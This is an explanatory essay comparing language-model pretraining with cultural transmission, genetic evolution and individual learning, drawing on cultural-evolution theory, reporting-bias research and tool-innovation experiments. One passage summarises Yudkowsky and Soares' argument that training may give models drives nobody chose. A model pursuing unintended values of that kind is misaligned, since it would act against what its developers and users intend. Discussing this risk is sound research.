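# Cultural transmission as an analogy for language-model pretraining

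## Genes, individual learning and culture as sources of behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Nobody writes its values into it directly, so researchers often use analogies to work out how a model will behave. Most compare its training with genetic evolution or with the learning one person does in a lifetime. A newer comparison treats the model as a newcomer to a culture, learning the knowledge and social norms of the people whose words it receives. This comparison draws on cultural evolution theory, a field dating from 1973 that uses mathematical models to describe how beliefs and practices pass from person to person.

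### How a language model comes about

Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and set those numbers at random. In the first and largest stage, *pretraining*, they run a huge body of mostly human-written text through the network. The text comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining lowers a quantity called cross-entropy loss:

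L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the network gave it. A token adds almost nothing to the loss when p is near 1, and much more as p approaches 0. An algorithm called gradient descent works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the step on the next batch of text.

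The result is a *base model*. It continues whatever text it is given, whether a recipe, a legal brief or a string of abuse. *Post-training* turns it into the assistant that people use. Engineers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

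The pretraining loss has no term for honesty or kindness. A base model acquires dispositions because they help predict text or come along with something that does, and post-training then reshapes them. Engineers cannot yet reliably infer these dispositions from the parameters, and tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to test. This makes precedent appealing, because if another process has already produced minds with values, the relation between that process and those values might also hold for language models.

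### Training as evolution, training as a lifetime

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the best-known version of the genetic analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their account, natural selection trained our ancestors only to spread their genes, but it produced creatures that like sweet food and sex. Once humans could, they invented sucralose and contraception, which satisfy these desires without providing calories or producing children. What humans want overlapped with genetic success in the ancestral environment but later diverged from it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to similarly give a model drives that nobody chose or could have foreseen.

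Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, uses the comparison to explain abilities, and says little about values. People learn without a separate training phase, from far less text, and often from a handful of examples. Pretraining differs on every count, so Buckman moves the match up a level. Pretraining corresponds to evolution, which slowly compressed the experience of countless ancestors into DNA. Human learning corresponds to *in-context learning*, a trained model's capacity to pick up a task from the text in front of it while its parameters stay fixed. He adds a mathematical point: under some assumptions, the expected change in a trait under selection follows the gradient of fitness. Quantitative genetics has a standard equation of this kind, which Russell Lande published in 1979:

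Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

The Lande equation, Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄, describes how selection changes a population's average trait values z̄. W̄ is the population's mean fitness, and the matrix G records how much heritable variation the traits have and how they vary together. A step of gradient descent, Δθ = −η ∇L, has a similar form, with parameters θ in place of traits, loss L in place of fitness and a step size η in place of G. The similarity is limited to the form of the update. Fitness and prediction loss are different targets, and an argument about values depends on the target.

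Buckman acknowledges a weakness in his analogy. Language models have more parameters than the human genome has letters, and a model at the start of a conversation can do far more than a newborn. He wonders whether engineers pack more into parameters than biology packs into DNA. They plainly do, since a base model's parameters encode the capital of Peru and the custom of tipping waiters, which no genome encodes.

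In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), the linguists Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro extend the genetic analogy to answer the claim that language models refute Noam Chomsky's theory of an innate grammar. They argue that if training resembles evolution, its success shows nothing about how children acquire language. In their analogy, variation comes from the random starting parameters and from each step of gradient descent, which they liken to a small mutation. The environment is a static archive of human writing, and selection is the requirement to predict that writing. Reinforcement learning from human ratings corresponds to sexual selection.

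The comparison between pretraining and evolution fails on the paper's own definition of evolution, which requires blind variation and selection over populations across generations. A pretraining run has a single network rather than a population, and its steps are not blind, since the algorithm computes a direction before it moves. The paper's estimate of evolutionary time is also shaky. A person would need some 2,855 years to read the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a figure the paper illustrates with an answer from ChatGPT. That is well short of the tens to hundreds of thousands of years that the paper allows for the evolution of human language. The paper also describes the network's architecture, which engineers fix before training, as a kind of digital genome. In that case, pretraining happens to an organism that already has its genes, and the counterpart of evolution is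 the engineers' trial and error over designs and loss functions.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who developed an account of value formation called shard theory in 2022, come out close to that position. The genome, they argue, can specify a brain that learns and some simple reward circuits, for sugar or for pain, but it has no way to write an adult's values into the brain. Those form within a life, as rewards and experience change the connections between neurons. Gradient descent also acts directly on the network that does the behaving, whereas natural selection acts on a recipe for building one. So Pope and Turner think that anyone who wants evidence about trained minds should look at how people come by their values, a process that has run billions of times and that we can watch. (Pope has also appealed to culture, to explain the sudden rise of human abilities, and Jan Kulveit disputes his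 account.)

Individual learning is a better analogy for post-training than for pretraining. A child acts and experiences the consequences, and in a limited sense so does a model in reinforcement learning. During pretraining, the model predicts words that other people have already written, and does nothing that the world could reward or punish. In an October 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called pretraining "crappy evolution", a makeshift way to reach a starting point for further learning. He also denied that the resulting models resemble animals, and said he prefers to call them ghosts because they come from imitating documents that people have put on the internet. Neither natural selection nor individual trial and error involves imitating what other people produce, but such imitation is the central topic of the study of culture.

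### Culture as an inheritance system

Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, the Stanford geneticists who wrote the first mathematical models of culture in 1973, defined culture broadly in their 1981 book *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, to cover "traits that are learned by any process of nongenetic transmission" (quoted in *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*). Their work was partly a political response to public claims at the time that genes determined intelligence. According to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024), the two wanted to show how much of children's resemblance to their parents came from the habits parents pass on, as well as from their genes. Their second model separated these two sources of resemblance and followed each across generations.

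Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, an ecologist, added psychology in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Their learners alter what they receive, which Boyd and Richerson call guided variation. They are also selective about what and whom they copy, for instance by following the majority more often than its share would warrant or by preferring people whom others respect. The resulting approach is called *dual inheritance theory* because it holds that people inherit through both genes and culture, and that each channel affects the other. Dairying is the standard example. Herding and milking spread as customs, and in populations that kept cattle for long enough, selection then favoured the genes that let adults digest milk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007), the theory requires only that what people acquire from others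 affects how populations change, not that culture works the way genes do.

Joseph Henrich, a Harvard professor of human evolutionary biology, gave an example to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025). European explorers took camels into the interior of Australia, and some escaped. Their descendants still live there because camels can smell water a mile away and detoxify much of what they eat. Explorers who lost their supplies regularly starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years. The camels inherited the abilities they needed through their genes and the foragers learned how to survive from their elders, but the explorers had to work it out alone and ran out of time.

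Some knowledge is very hard for one person to discover alone. Bitter cassava contains cyanide, and a light rinse improves the taste but leaves enough poison to cause harm over years. South American peoples developed a long process that removes it. When the plant reached Africa without the process, people ate it badly prepared and fell ill. Few people would trace an illness to a meal they have eaten for years, so personal trial and error is misleading. In Henrich's account, the process arose through copying, as households that took more trouble stayed healthier and their neighbours imitated them. When asked about such practices, people tend to say that it is the custom.

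| | What passes on | From whom | How fast it can spread | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | Discrete stretches of DNA | Two biological parents, once | Over many generations | Very high |
| Individual learning | Nothing, unless somebody copies the learner | The learner's own experience | Within one life, and it ends there | No copy, so none to measure |
| Culture | Beliefs, skills, norms, languages | Parents, teachers, peers, strangers, books | Within a generation | Lower and uneven |

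*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) adds two differences between genes and culture. Cultural transmission tolerates much larger changes from one copy to the next, and people often design cultural variants, whereas genetic selection is typically blind. Language also lets a group change its behaviour faster than natural selection could, which is why *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) counts the origin of language among the major transitions in evolution.

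People often pick up a behaviour with little literal copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a guest who tastes a sponge cake and bakes one at home. She rebuilds something similar from what she already knows about baking, without reproducing the recipe. Many cultural traits persist because people with shared background knowledge reconstruct them in this way. When copying is loose, a useful variant survives only if the pressure in its favour is strong, and students of culture generally believe that this pressure is stronger in culture than in genetics.

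Cultural traits spread by three routes, usually known by the names Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman gave them. *Vertical* transmission runs from parents to children, *oblique* transmission from other members of the older generation, and *horizontal* transmission between members of the same generation. Human genes are transmitted only vertically. The main result from models of cultural transmission, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is that culture changes faster when it spreads horizontally.

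Estimates of how much is transmitted by each route vary with the method. Barry Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza found in 1986 that the Aka, foragers in the Central African Republic, had learned over 80 per cent of the skills and behaviours in the study from their parents. Later fieldwork in the region suggests that people learn mainly from their parents early in life and from other adults later, as Ammar, Fogarty and Kandler (2025) note in *Memory, innovation and vertical learning*. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, by Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues, compares American undergraduates with their parents and friends. The 203 students whose parents both replied resembled their parents most in religion, with a correlation of 0.57, and much less in politics, at 0.32. Such correlations cannot separate what parents taught from the effects of genes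 or a shared neighbourhood. Henrich's example from patent records avoids part of that problem. People who grew up in Boston tend to patent in biotechnology and people from Silicon Valley in computing, even after both have moved to New York.

Pretraining most resembles oblique transmission, because a base model learns from people who are not its parents and who wrote before it existed. Very few of them meant to teach it anything. The model learns from more people than any human learner has, and has less contact with them.

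### When it pays to learn from others

Theorists have modelled when natural selection favours genetically fixed behaviour, individual learning or copying from others. Henrich told Patel that in these models the answer depends on how quickly the environment changes. When it changes slowly, selection can build the behaviour into the genes. When it changes very fast, the previous generation knows nothing worth copying, and individuals do better learning on their own. Selection favours cultural learning at rates of change between these two.

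The three sources can be compared with a calculation simpler than the published models. Suppose that the right behaviour is worth 1, and that the environment changes between one generation and the next with probability u, which makes the old behaviour worthless. Someone who works out the behaviour alone always succeeds but loses 0.3 to time and danger, leaving 0.7. Someone who copies a successful elder loses 0.05 to the capacity to copy and succeeds unless the environment has changed, so the expected value is 0.95 − u. A genetic instinct involves no such loss, but suppose that selection needs 100 generations to establish it. It then works only if the environment has stayed the same for that long, so its expected value is (1 − u)¹⁰⁰.

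With these numbers, instinct does best if the environment changes less often than about once in 1,900 generations. Copying does best if it changes more often than that, up to once every four generations, and individual learning does best if it changes more often still. Different costs would move these boundaries but not change their order. The sketch assumes that the elder had the right behaviour, which fails in a population where everyone copies without checking.

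Simulations support the general pattern but complicate it. In *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning*, simulated learners lost all ability to learn in the most stable environments and mostly evolved to learn alone in the least stable ones. In between, many populations settled on a mixture of individual and social learning. Pure social learning evolved in some runs, but often with poorer performance.

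A more serious qualification comes from the same group that studied vertical learning. Most older models allow each individual one behaviour at a time, so learning a new one means losing the old. *Social learning and memory* (Ammar, Fogarty and Kandler, 2023) simulated 200 individuals, with room for either one or many variants, over 500 generations in an environment that switched between two states. With room for one variant, the simulation reproduced the usual result that populations rely less on social learning in less stable environments. With a large store and no forgetting, the rate of change hardly mattered. When individuals could also forget variants they rarely used, social learning increased with instability. Old knowledge stayed useful because the old conditions came back. It would not stay useful in an environment that kept producing new conditions, which the simulation did not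 test.

A language model stores an enormous number of variants, from medieval remedies to current dosing guidelines, so the version with memory is the closer match. Its parameters also stay fixed after release unless somebody trains it further. What it absorbed will help it in situations that its writers met and described, including rare ones. The theory gives less reason to rely on copied behaviour in situations that are new to everybody, which include some of those in which people most want to know an AI system's values.

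### One learner and a whole culture

Discussions of language models often miss the distinction between cultural transmission and cultural evolution. *Cultural transmission* is the passing of variants from person to person, where a variant is one of several alternative beliefs, practices or phrasings that people can acquire. *Cultural evolution* is change over time in how common the variants are in a population. A child in Cornwall who learns to make a pasty takes part in cultural transmission. Cornwall's culture evolved when English replaced Cornish as the language of most people there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar pair of examples to warn against confusing the traits of individuals with "the culture" of a group. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, culture evolves when socially acquired information varies across individuals or groups and that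 variation changes over time.

Pretraining transmits culture to a single network from a fixed archive, and nothing in the archive becomes more or less common because the network has read it. Calling pretraining "cultural evolution" is therefore the same mistake as calling it genetic evolution, because both terms imply a population and pretraining has none. The writers' culture did evolve, over thousands of years, and the archive records some of the outcome. It includes rules about promises and the treatment of strangers that were long used and revised by people who had to live with them. A model receives these rules as a child does, without going through the history that produced them. If competition between groups favoured cooperative norms, as some theorists argue, that would help explain what the text contains, but whether a network takes up those norms as its own depends on how it learns.

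One objection to calling cultural transmission inheritance applies less to language models than to people. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* uses the Price equation, a general mathematical description of how selection changes a population, to derive two conditions for inheritance: influence must run in one direction, and an observer must be able to tell who influenced whom and by how much. Conversation often fails the first condition. If one colleague suggests a theory, another drafts it and the two revise it by email, they have influenced each other and neither has inherited anything. Pretraining meets the first condition because the people who wrote the training documents learn nothing from the network during the run. The second condition is harder to meet. Each document changes the parameters slightly, and its share can be estimated in principle, but doing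 so takes a lot of computation.

Populations of models could also undergo cultural evolution. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* argues that deployed agents built on language models will undergo it, through transmission from earlier base models to later ones or between agents as they interact. Cultural evolution would require many models, variation among them and several rounds of copying, none of which a single pretraining run has.

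### What an analogy can offer

An analogy is strongest when two processes share a mechanism, because if they work the same way in the respects that matter, a finding about one is evidence about the other. Lande's equation supports this kind of claim for evolution and gradient descent, but only for how each follows a gradient. Pope and Turner claim a shared mechanism for brains and neural networks, arguing that learning in both changes the system that produces behaviour.

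An analogy can also be useful by making a prediction that people then check, even if nobody understands why the analogy works. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro predict that if training gives a network something like an innate grammar, a trained model should learn an unfamiliar human language from little data and struggle with an invented language that breaks the rules all human languages follow. They describe the test but leave it to others to run.

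The remaining comparisons, such as "ghosts" and "crappy evolution", are metaphors. They may be apt and may give researchers ideas, but no experiment could show them false.

Cultural transmission and pretraining may share a mechanism, since in both the learner's behaviour comes from what other people have said and done. The three analogies also lead to different predictions about a model's values. Under the genetic analogy, as Yudkowsky and Soares use it, the values will be odd by-products of training that hardly anyone could guess from the training text. Under the individual-learning analogy, they will depend on what earned reward, though little in pretraining counts as reward. Under the cultural analogy, they should resemble the values people express in the text, and changing the mix of text while keeping the training procedure constant should change them in the same direction.

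## What part of a culture reaches a model through text

The prediction that a model's values will resemble those in its training text depends on two premises. The first is that text records much of what a culture knows and how its members expect one another to behave. The second is that a model must represent both to predict the text well. If both premises are true, the model learns much of the culture without living through the events that produced it. For example, a base model can describe how to make bitter cassava safe to eat because people wrote the process down.

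Both premises are partly true. How much of a culture reaches the model depends on what people write and on how much of that writing a model has to learn in order to predict it.

### What people do not write down

Many of the world's cultures have left little writing. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, note that only 4,178 of the 7,168 living languages use a writing system, and that no sign language has a widely used written form. Even in Europe and the United States, most people learned to read only in the last century or so. Having a script also does not ensure that a model will learn a language, since BLOOM, the most multilingual model they cite, covers only 46. Models must learn about peoples who write little largely from outsiders, such as missionaries and anthropologists, which probably contributes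 to the Western skew researchers have measured in models' answers.

Writing also omits much of what happens when people talk, including tone of voice, gesture and timing. According to Cuskley and colleagues, people in conversation notice when a reply takes longer than about half a second. Speakers follow this timing convention without explicit instruction, and a transcript rarely shows it.

Bodily skill is harder still to put into words. A recipe that calls for "smooth and elastic" dough mostly helps readers who have handled dough before. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) reports a possible case of this in language models. People and models were asked which of four objects they would use to cut a cucumber into cubes without a kitchen knife. The best choice was a ruler, which 80 per cent of the people picked. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o usually picked a vegetable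 peeler, on the grounds that a ruler is not sharp enough. A ruler is too blunt to cut most things, but it is thin and hard enough to cut a cucumber, and Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this may be difficult to learn without handling such objects. A single question put to two older models is weak evidence, but it illustrates the kind of gap to look for.

People rarely write down what everybody knows, such as that grass is green. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces this to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, by which speakers tell their listeners as much as they need to know and no more. Unusual things get a lot of coverage. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of plane crashes, which news reports mention far more often than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common. Researchers call this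 mismatch between text and world *reporting bias*. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), text under-represents likely events and over-represents unlikely ones.

Suppose that 99 in 100 sheep are white, and that writers mention a sheep's colour 1% of the time when it is white but 50% of the time when it is black. If 10,000 sheep appear in the text, writers will mention the colour of 99 of the 9,900 white ones and 50 of the 100 black ones. A model that counted these mentions would estimate that about a third of all sheep are black, when the true figure is 1%.

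But text also contains indirect evidence. Calling a wayward son the black sheep of the family makes sense only if most sheep are some other colour. A model that learns from such clues could correct for reporting bias, and larger models seem to do so at least in part. Earlier studies repeatedly found that small models such as GPT-2 amplify the bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models trained only on text can overcome some kinds of reporting bias, namely those that come from which words occur close together. Colour is one of the simplest facts about an object, so their result doesn't show how well models recover facts that are harder to express in a word.

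Reporting bias probably distorts a model's picture of norms less than its picture of how often things happen. Newspapers report far more murders than a reader would ever witness, so a model that took the news as a sample of ordinary life would overestimate how violent people are. But the same reports describe the arrest, the trial and the neighbours' horror. A norm is a shared rule whose breach draws disapproval, and writing about a breach usually records that disapproval. Text is most likely to omit norms that people rarely break or hardly notice, such as how long to hold a stranger's gaze. A model is therefore likely to learn more about a culture's rules on theft than about its small courtesies.

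### What a model must learn in order to predict

A model could in principle predict text by memorising it, while representing very little of what the text is about. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses as well as a person because a large team has stored a good answer to every question a judge might ask. Most philosophers would not call such a machine intelligent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) treats the idea that language models are such machines as the hypothesis to refute. Neural networks can memorise the answers to millions of questions even when researchers have assigned those answers at random, so the hypothesis is not absurd.

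Millière and Buckner argue that language models can flexibly blend patterns from their training data into new text. The pretraining procedure gives a reason to expect this. Much of each batch of text is new to the network, so memorising earlier documents does little to lower the loss on the next batch. A model can better predict how a host in an unfamiliar novel will react to a guest's remark if it represents whether the remark was an insult and how hosts in that setting respond to insults.

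The statistician Cosma Shalizi describes the same ability in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth. In his account, a model answers a prompt by sampling from the text likely to follow it. Most prompts have never occurred before, so the model has to treat different-looking contexts as similar and pool what it has learned about them. Statisticians call this smoothing. It lets the model answer new questions sensibly, but it also makes the model ignore some distinctions between contexts.

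Losing distinctions matters a great deal for norms, because much of a norm is in its exceptions. Every culture has rules about when a person may lie or refuse a guest. A model will probably learn the exceptions that thousands of documents discuss, but where only a small community recognises an exception, it may learn just the general rule. A model can therefore represent a culture's norms accurately in broad outline but get the details wrong.

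Cuskley and colleagues make the more basic objection that a language model has access only to written forms and never to the things those forms stand for. They compare it to someone who learns how Spanish letters sound and then reads definitions aloud from a Spanish dictionary to anyone who asks. Spanish speakers would get good answers, although the reader understands none of them. Cuskley and colleagues do accept that language is itself a model of the world, and that a system trained on enough of it can build something like a model of the world too.

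This objection matters if we want to know whether a language model understands honesty as a person does. It matters much less if we want to know what the model will do, because a representation that reliably distinguishes honest answers from dishonest ones can affect behaviour whether or not it counts as understanding. The dictionary reader also has an easier job than a language model, because he only looks up entries that others have written, while a model has to produce new text.

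### A library or an heir

Even a model that represents a culture in detail might only store it. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) take roughly this position in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They argue that it is a mistake to treat language models as individual agents and debate how intelligent they are. They classify language models as *cultural technologies*, alongside writing, print, libraries and the internet, because the models give people access to what others have written.

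"Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation" distinguishes two kinds of mental process. Some processes transmit beliefs and practices faithfully, whether or not they are accurate. Others, such as perception and causal inference, seek the truth by testing beliefs against the world and revising them. Cultural evolution needs both, because imitation can only spread what someone has already discovered. Pretraining has no step that checks whether the people who wrote the text were right. On this account, a language model is a powerful device for imitation that depends on people for its discoveries.

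In 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans published a version of this view in *Science* as *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. Shalizi's post explains that all technologies pass from person to person, but a cultural technology, such as printing, changes how that transmission happens. He compares language models to the paper card catalogues that once led readers to books. When someone asks a chatbot for a job application letter, the system connects the applicant with the writers of hundreds or thousands of earlier letters, much as a catalogue would, but the applicant gets a blend of their work and never learns their names.

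People who accept this description can still disagree about what follows from it. Farrell distinguishes four positions in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, a post on his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. He calls the one closest to his own "Gopnikism". It treats culture mainly as a store of useful information people gained by experimenting with the world. He and Shalizi add that culture also contains "formulas, templates, conventions, and indeed tropes and stereotypes", and that models summarise and recombine these, much as markets and bureaucracies simplify a complicated world. "Interactionism" draws on the anthropologist Dan Sperber, who argued that stories and ideas change as they pass between people until they suit the human mind. If so, a model's effect on culture depends largely on how readers interpret its output. Farrell asks which questions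 each position is good for, rather than choosing between them.

Inheriting norms in the full sense means acting on some of them and rejecting the rest. A daughter who has learned her mother's views on lending money, for example, will eventually have to lend some or refuse. A library can hold an abolitionist's pamphlet next to a slaveholder's defence of slavery, but nothing it does depends on which of them is right.

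A base model is closer to a library than to a member of a culture. It will continue texts that express opposing values, and predicting a writer's next sentence is different from wanting to do as the writer does. Post-training favours some of the cultural variants in the training text over others. Afterwards, the model answers in much the same manner from one conversation to the next, and it says yes if someone asks whether slavery was wrong. Pretraining supplied those variants, so an account of the model's values needs to cover both stages.

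Shalizi would resist calling even this model an heir. In his view, language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and don't even have goals in the sense that a thermostat does. He argues that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. This may be a correct account of the mechanism, but it does little to settle how to treat the result. If a model writes a command to delete a file and a computer runs it, the file is deleted whether or not the model wanted that. Anyone who has to live with such systems needs to know which norms their actions will follow, and we want to know the same about an heir.

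### Using familiar objects in new ways

Yiu and colleagues tested their claim with an experiment on tools. Participants had to achieve a goal without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot would work because they can trace around its base. In a separate task, participants saw the same objects and chose the one that "would go best" with the missing tool. The psychologists regarded this second task as a test of imitation, since it requires only familiar associations, and the first as a test of innovation.

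The participants were 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and five language models. The models received each problem six times, once for each possible order of the three options, because the order affected their answers. Random choice would score 33 per cent.

| Participants | Chose the object that goes with the tool | Chose the object that does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
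| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The oldest of OpenAI's three models, text-davinci-003, scored far below chance on new uses, so it must have favored a wrong answer, most likely the associated object. GPT-4's score was much closer to the children's. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation. They were cautious about explaining why GPT-4 did better than the other models, since it had also trained on images and human feedback.

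They also described experiments with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain blocks are placed on it. In some versions a single block works, and in others it takes a combination. Because the machine and the word are both invented, nobody can solve the puzzle by remembering what others have said. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by playing with the blocks. ChatGPT and two Google models, PaLM and LaMDA, received a written record of what the children tried and what happened, but did not find the right rule. Some of the models' answers cited the group's own earlier papers on blicket detectors. Publishing a test can make it less useful for later models, which may train on the paper that describes it.

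These results are now dated, and Gjerde and colleagues question whether they were interpreted correctly in the first place. The gap between children and adults on new uses was 10.5 points, and the gap between children and GPT-4 was 9.3, yet nobody concluded that children cannot innovate. Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems of the same kind, so that no model could have seen the answers, and added a fourth option to make guessing harder. In the second of their two experiments, 101 people answered 88.2 per cent correctly. GPT-4o scored 81.3 per cent, or 86.0 per cent when the prompt asked it to assess each object before choosing. The higher score was not statistically significantly different from the human score. GPT-3.5 scored 46.7 per cent on the same problems.

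The written answers show what had improved. In one problem, which was to carry water without a glass, the best object was a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 tended to object that a cap is for keeping water out, and chose it 10 per cent of the time. GPT-4o recognised that a waterproof cap turned upside down would hold water, and chose it every time. When the psychologists raised the number of objects to nine, people's scores fell to 79.1 per cent and GPT-4o's to 71.0, so people kept a clear lead. But the claim that models trained to predict text can only match objects by association looks hard to defend.

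*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent test, seems to point the other way. It gave ten models some 14,000 problems set in ordinary household scenes. A model had to name both the object to use and the exact part of it, such as the tip of a key for opening a sealed box. On average, the models chose the expected object 51 per cent of the time, and the expected object and part only 19 per cent of the time. They did better on common uses than on rare ones, as one would expect if they relied on familiar examples, although people might show the same pattern.

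The low scores are hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 generated the problems and their answers, but it matched the answer key on both object and part only 18 per cent of the time when it took the test. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 19 per cent. Either working back from a problem to its answer is far harder than inventing the problem, or many of the problems have good solutions that the key marks as wrong. A language model checked for better alternatives, but the main results compare the models only with one another, so they do not show how often people would agree with the key. The study also did not test the newest models. It is better evidence that models struggle to reason about the parts of objects than that they are worse than people at finding new uses.

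None of these experiments tests norms, but they are relevant to values because people also have to apply norms to cases that the people who made them never imagined, and knowing what a rule is for helps with that. A model that has learned only that swimming caps go with swimming would probably be bad at applying norms to new cases too. One that can infer what a cap's material makes possible has at least a related ability, though it might still apply a rule badly or ignore it.

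### Models that act

The most important objection to the library comparison is that many language models now do more than answer questions. Companies have turned them into *agents*, which pursue a task over many steps by running code, searching the web or operating other software. Qian and colleagues note that recent models can complete tasks that take hundreds of actions. An agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again has learned something that no document told it. If its developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the attempts that worked, what it learned also changes its parameters. A library does not learn in either way. Yiu and colleagues acknowledged that reinforcement learning is closer to how children learn, although the two reinforcement learning algorithms they tested on the blicket problem also did poorly.

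Evans, who co-wrote the *Science* article, has since moved some way towards this objection. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes AI as both a mirror of culture and an engine of it. Researchers can use a model to measure what a culture contains, but the same model is also "a new actor rewriting it". Guilbeault et al. still call AI a cultural and social technology, and reject the idea that it is best understood as a humanlike mind. They admit that these commitments are in some tension. They also expect that the more models take part in a culture, the less well a measurement of its present state will predict where it goes next.

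The objection is stronger for knowledge than for norms. An agent finds out within seconds whether a program runs, so it can quickly surpass its sources in programming. The effects of a bad norm can take years to appear, as the harm from badly prepared cassava did, and can fall on people the agent never meets. Its ideas about how to treat people therefore still come mostly from what others have written and what its developers chose to reward.

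## How people learn from one another and how a model learns from text

People get most of their ideas about how to treat others from those around them, but they do not absorb everything they see and hear. They attend to some people more than to others, work out what those people are trying to do, and often decide not to copy them. Pretraining includes none of these steps. The analogy can therefore support only predictions about a model's values that depend on what the two processes share.

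### When to copy, whom and what

Researchers call the rules of thumb that people use to learn from others *social learning strategies*. Some govern when to copy, such as when finding out for oneself would be dangerous, as with unfamiliar mushrooms. Others govern whom to copy. Children take account of how familiar, how old and how trustworthy a person is, according to *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*. Henrich told Patel that even young children prefer to learn from healthier and more successful people.

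Learners need some judgement to pick the right person to copy. In the foraging societies that anthropologists have studied, men run fastest in their early twenties, but the best hunters are 36 to 40, because they know more about tracks and animals. A boy learning to hunt would do better to copy one of these older men than the fastest runner. Henrich also expects that people do better to copy someone younger when a culture changes quickly.

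What people copy depends on what they think the other person is trying to do. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes an experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király in which 14-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a light panel by bending over and pressing it with her forehead. When her hands lay free on the table, the infants used their foreheads too. Another group saw her do the same with a cloth wrapped around her upper body and hands, as if she were cold, and these infants used their hands. The usual interpretation is that the infants inferred she used her head because her hands were busy or, if her hands were free, because she had some other reason to.

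### Copying without understanding

Working out a demonstrator's goal helps a learner only if she can see how each action serves it. Bitter cassava is the standard example of a case where she cannot, because processing removes its bad taste before its poison. If a cook skipped the steps that seemed pointless, the meal would taste good, and goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, would appear only much later. A learner in this position does best to copy the whole procedure, including the steps that seem pointless.

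People also make good tools that they cannot fully explain. The anthropologists Jacob Harris, Kim Hill and Robert Boyd asked the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, how their bows work. The bow makers had learned some mechanics from using bows, but did not know about the compression of the wood, which matters a great deal. They also could not say how a different wood would behave, because they had only ever made bows the way they had learned to. Henrich thinks such caution is sensible, since almost any change to a good tool makes it worse. He adds that many improvements began as copying mistakes.

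Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, compared how far chimpanzees and children will copy steps that do nothing. They used a box with two holes. A bolt covered the top hole, and a rod pushed into it only struck a barrier. A door covered the front hole, which led to the reward. A human demonstrator drew the bolt, poked the rod into the top hole, then opened the door and pulled out the reward with the rod. The box was either opaque, which hid the fact that the steps at the top were useless, or clear, so that anyone could see the rod hit the barrier.

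The participants were 12 wild-born chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland. Each participant watched three demonstrations before the first attempt and one more before each of the next two, then repeated the procedure with the other box. Horner and Whiten counted how many of the rod insertions were into the useless hole.

| Group (median share of insertions into the useless hole) | Opaque box | Clear box |
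|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees who began with the opaque box | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees who began with the clear box | 8% | 0% |
| Children who began with the opaque box | 71% | 80% |
| Children who began with the clear box | 80% | 75% |

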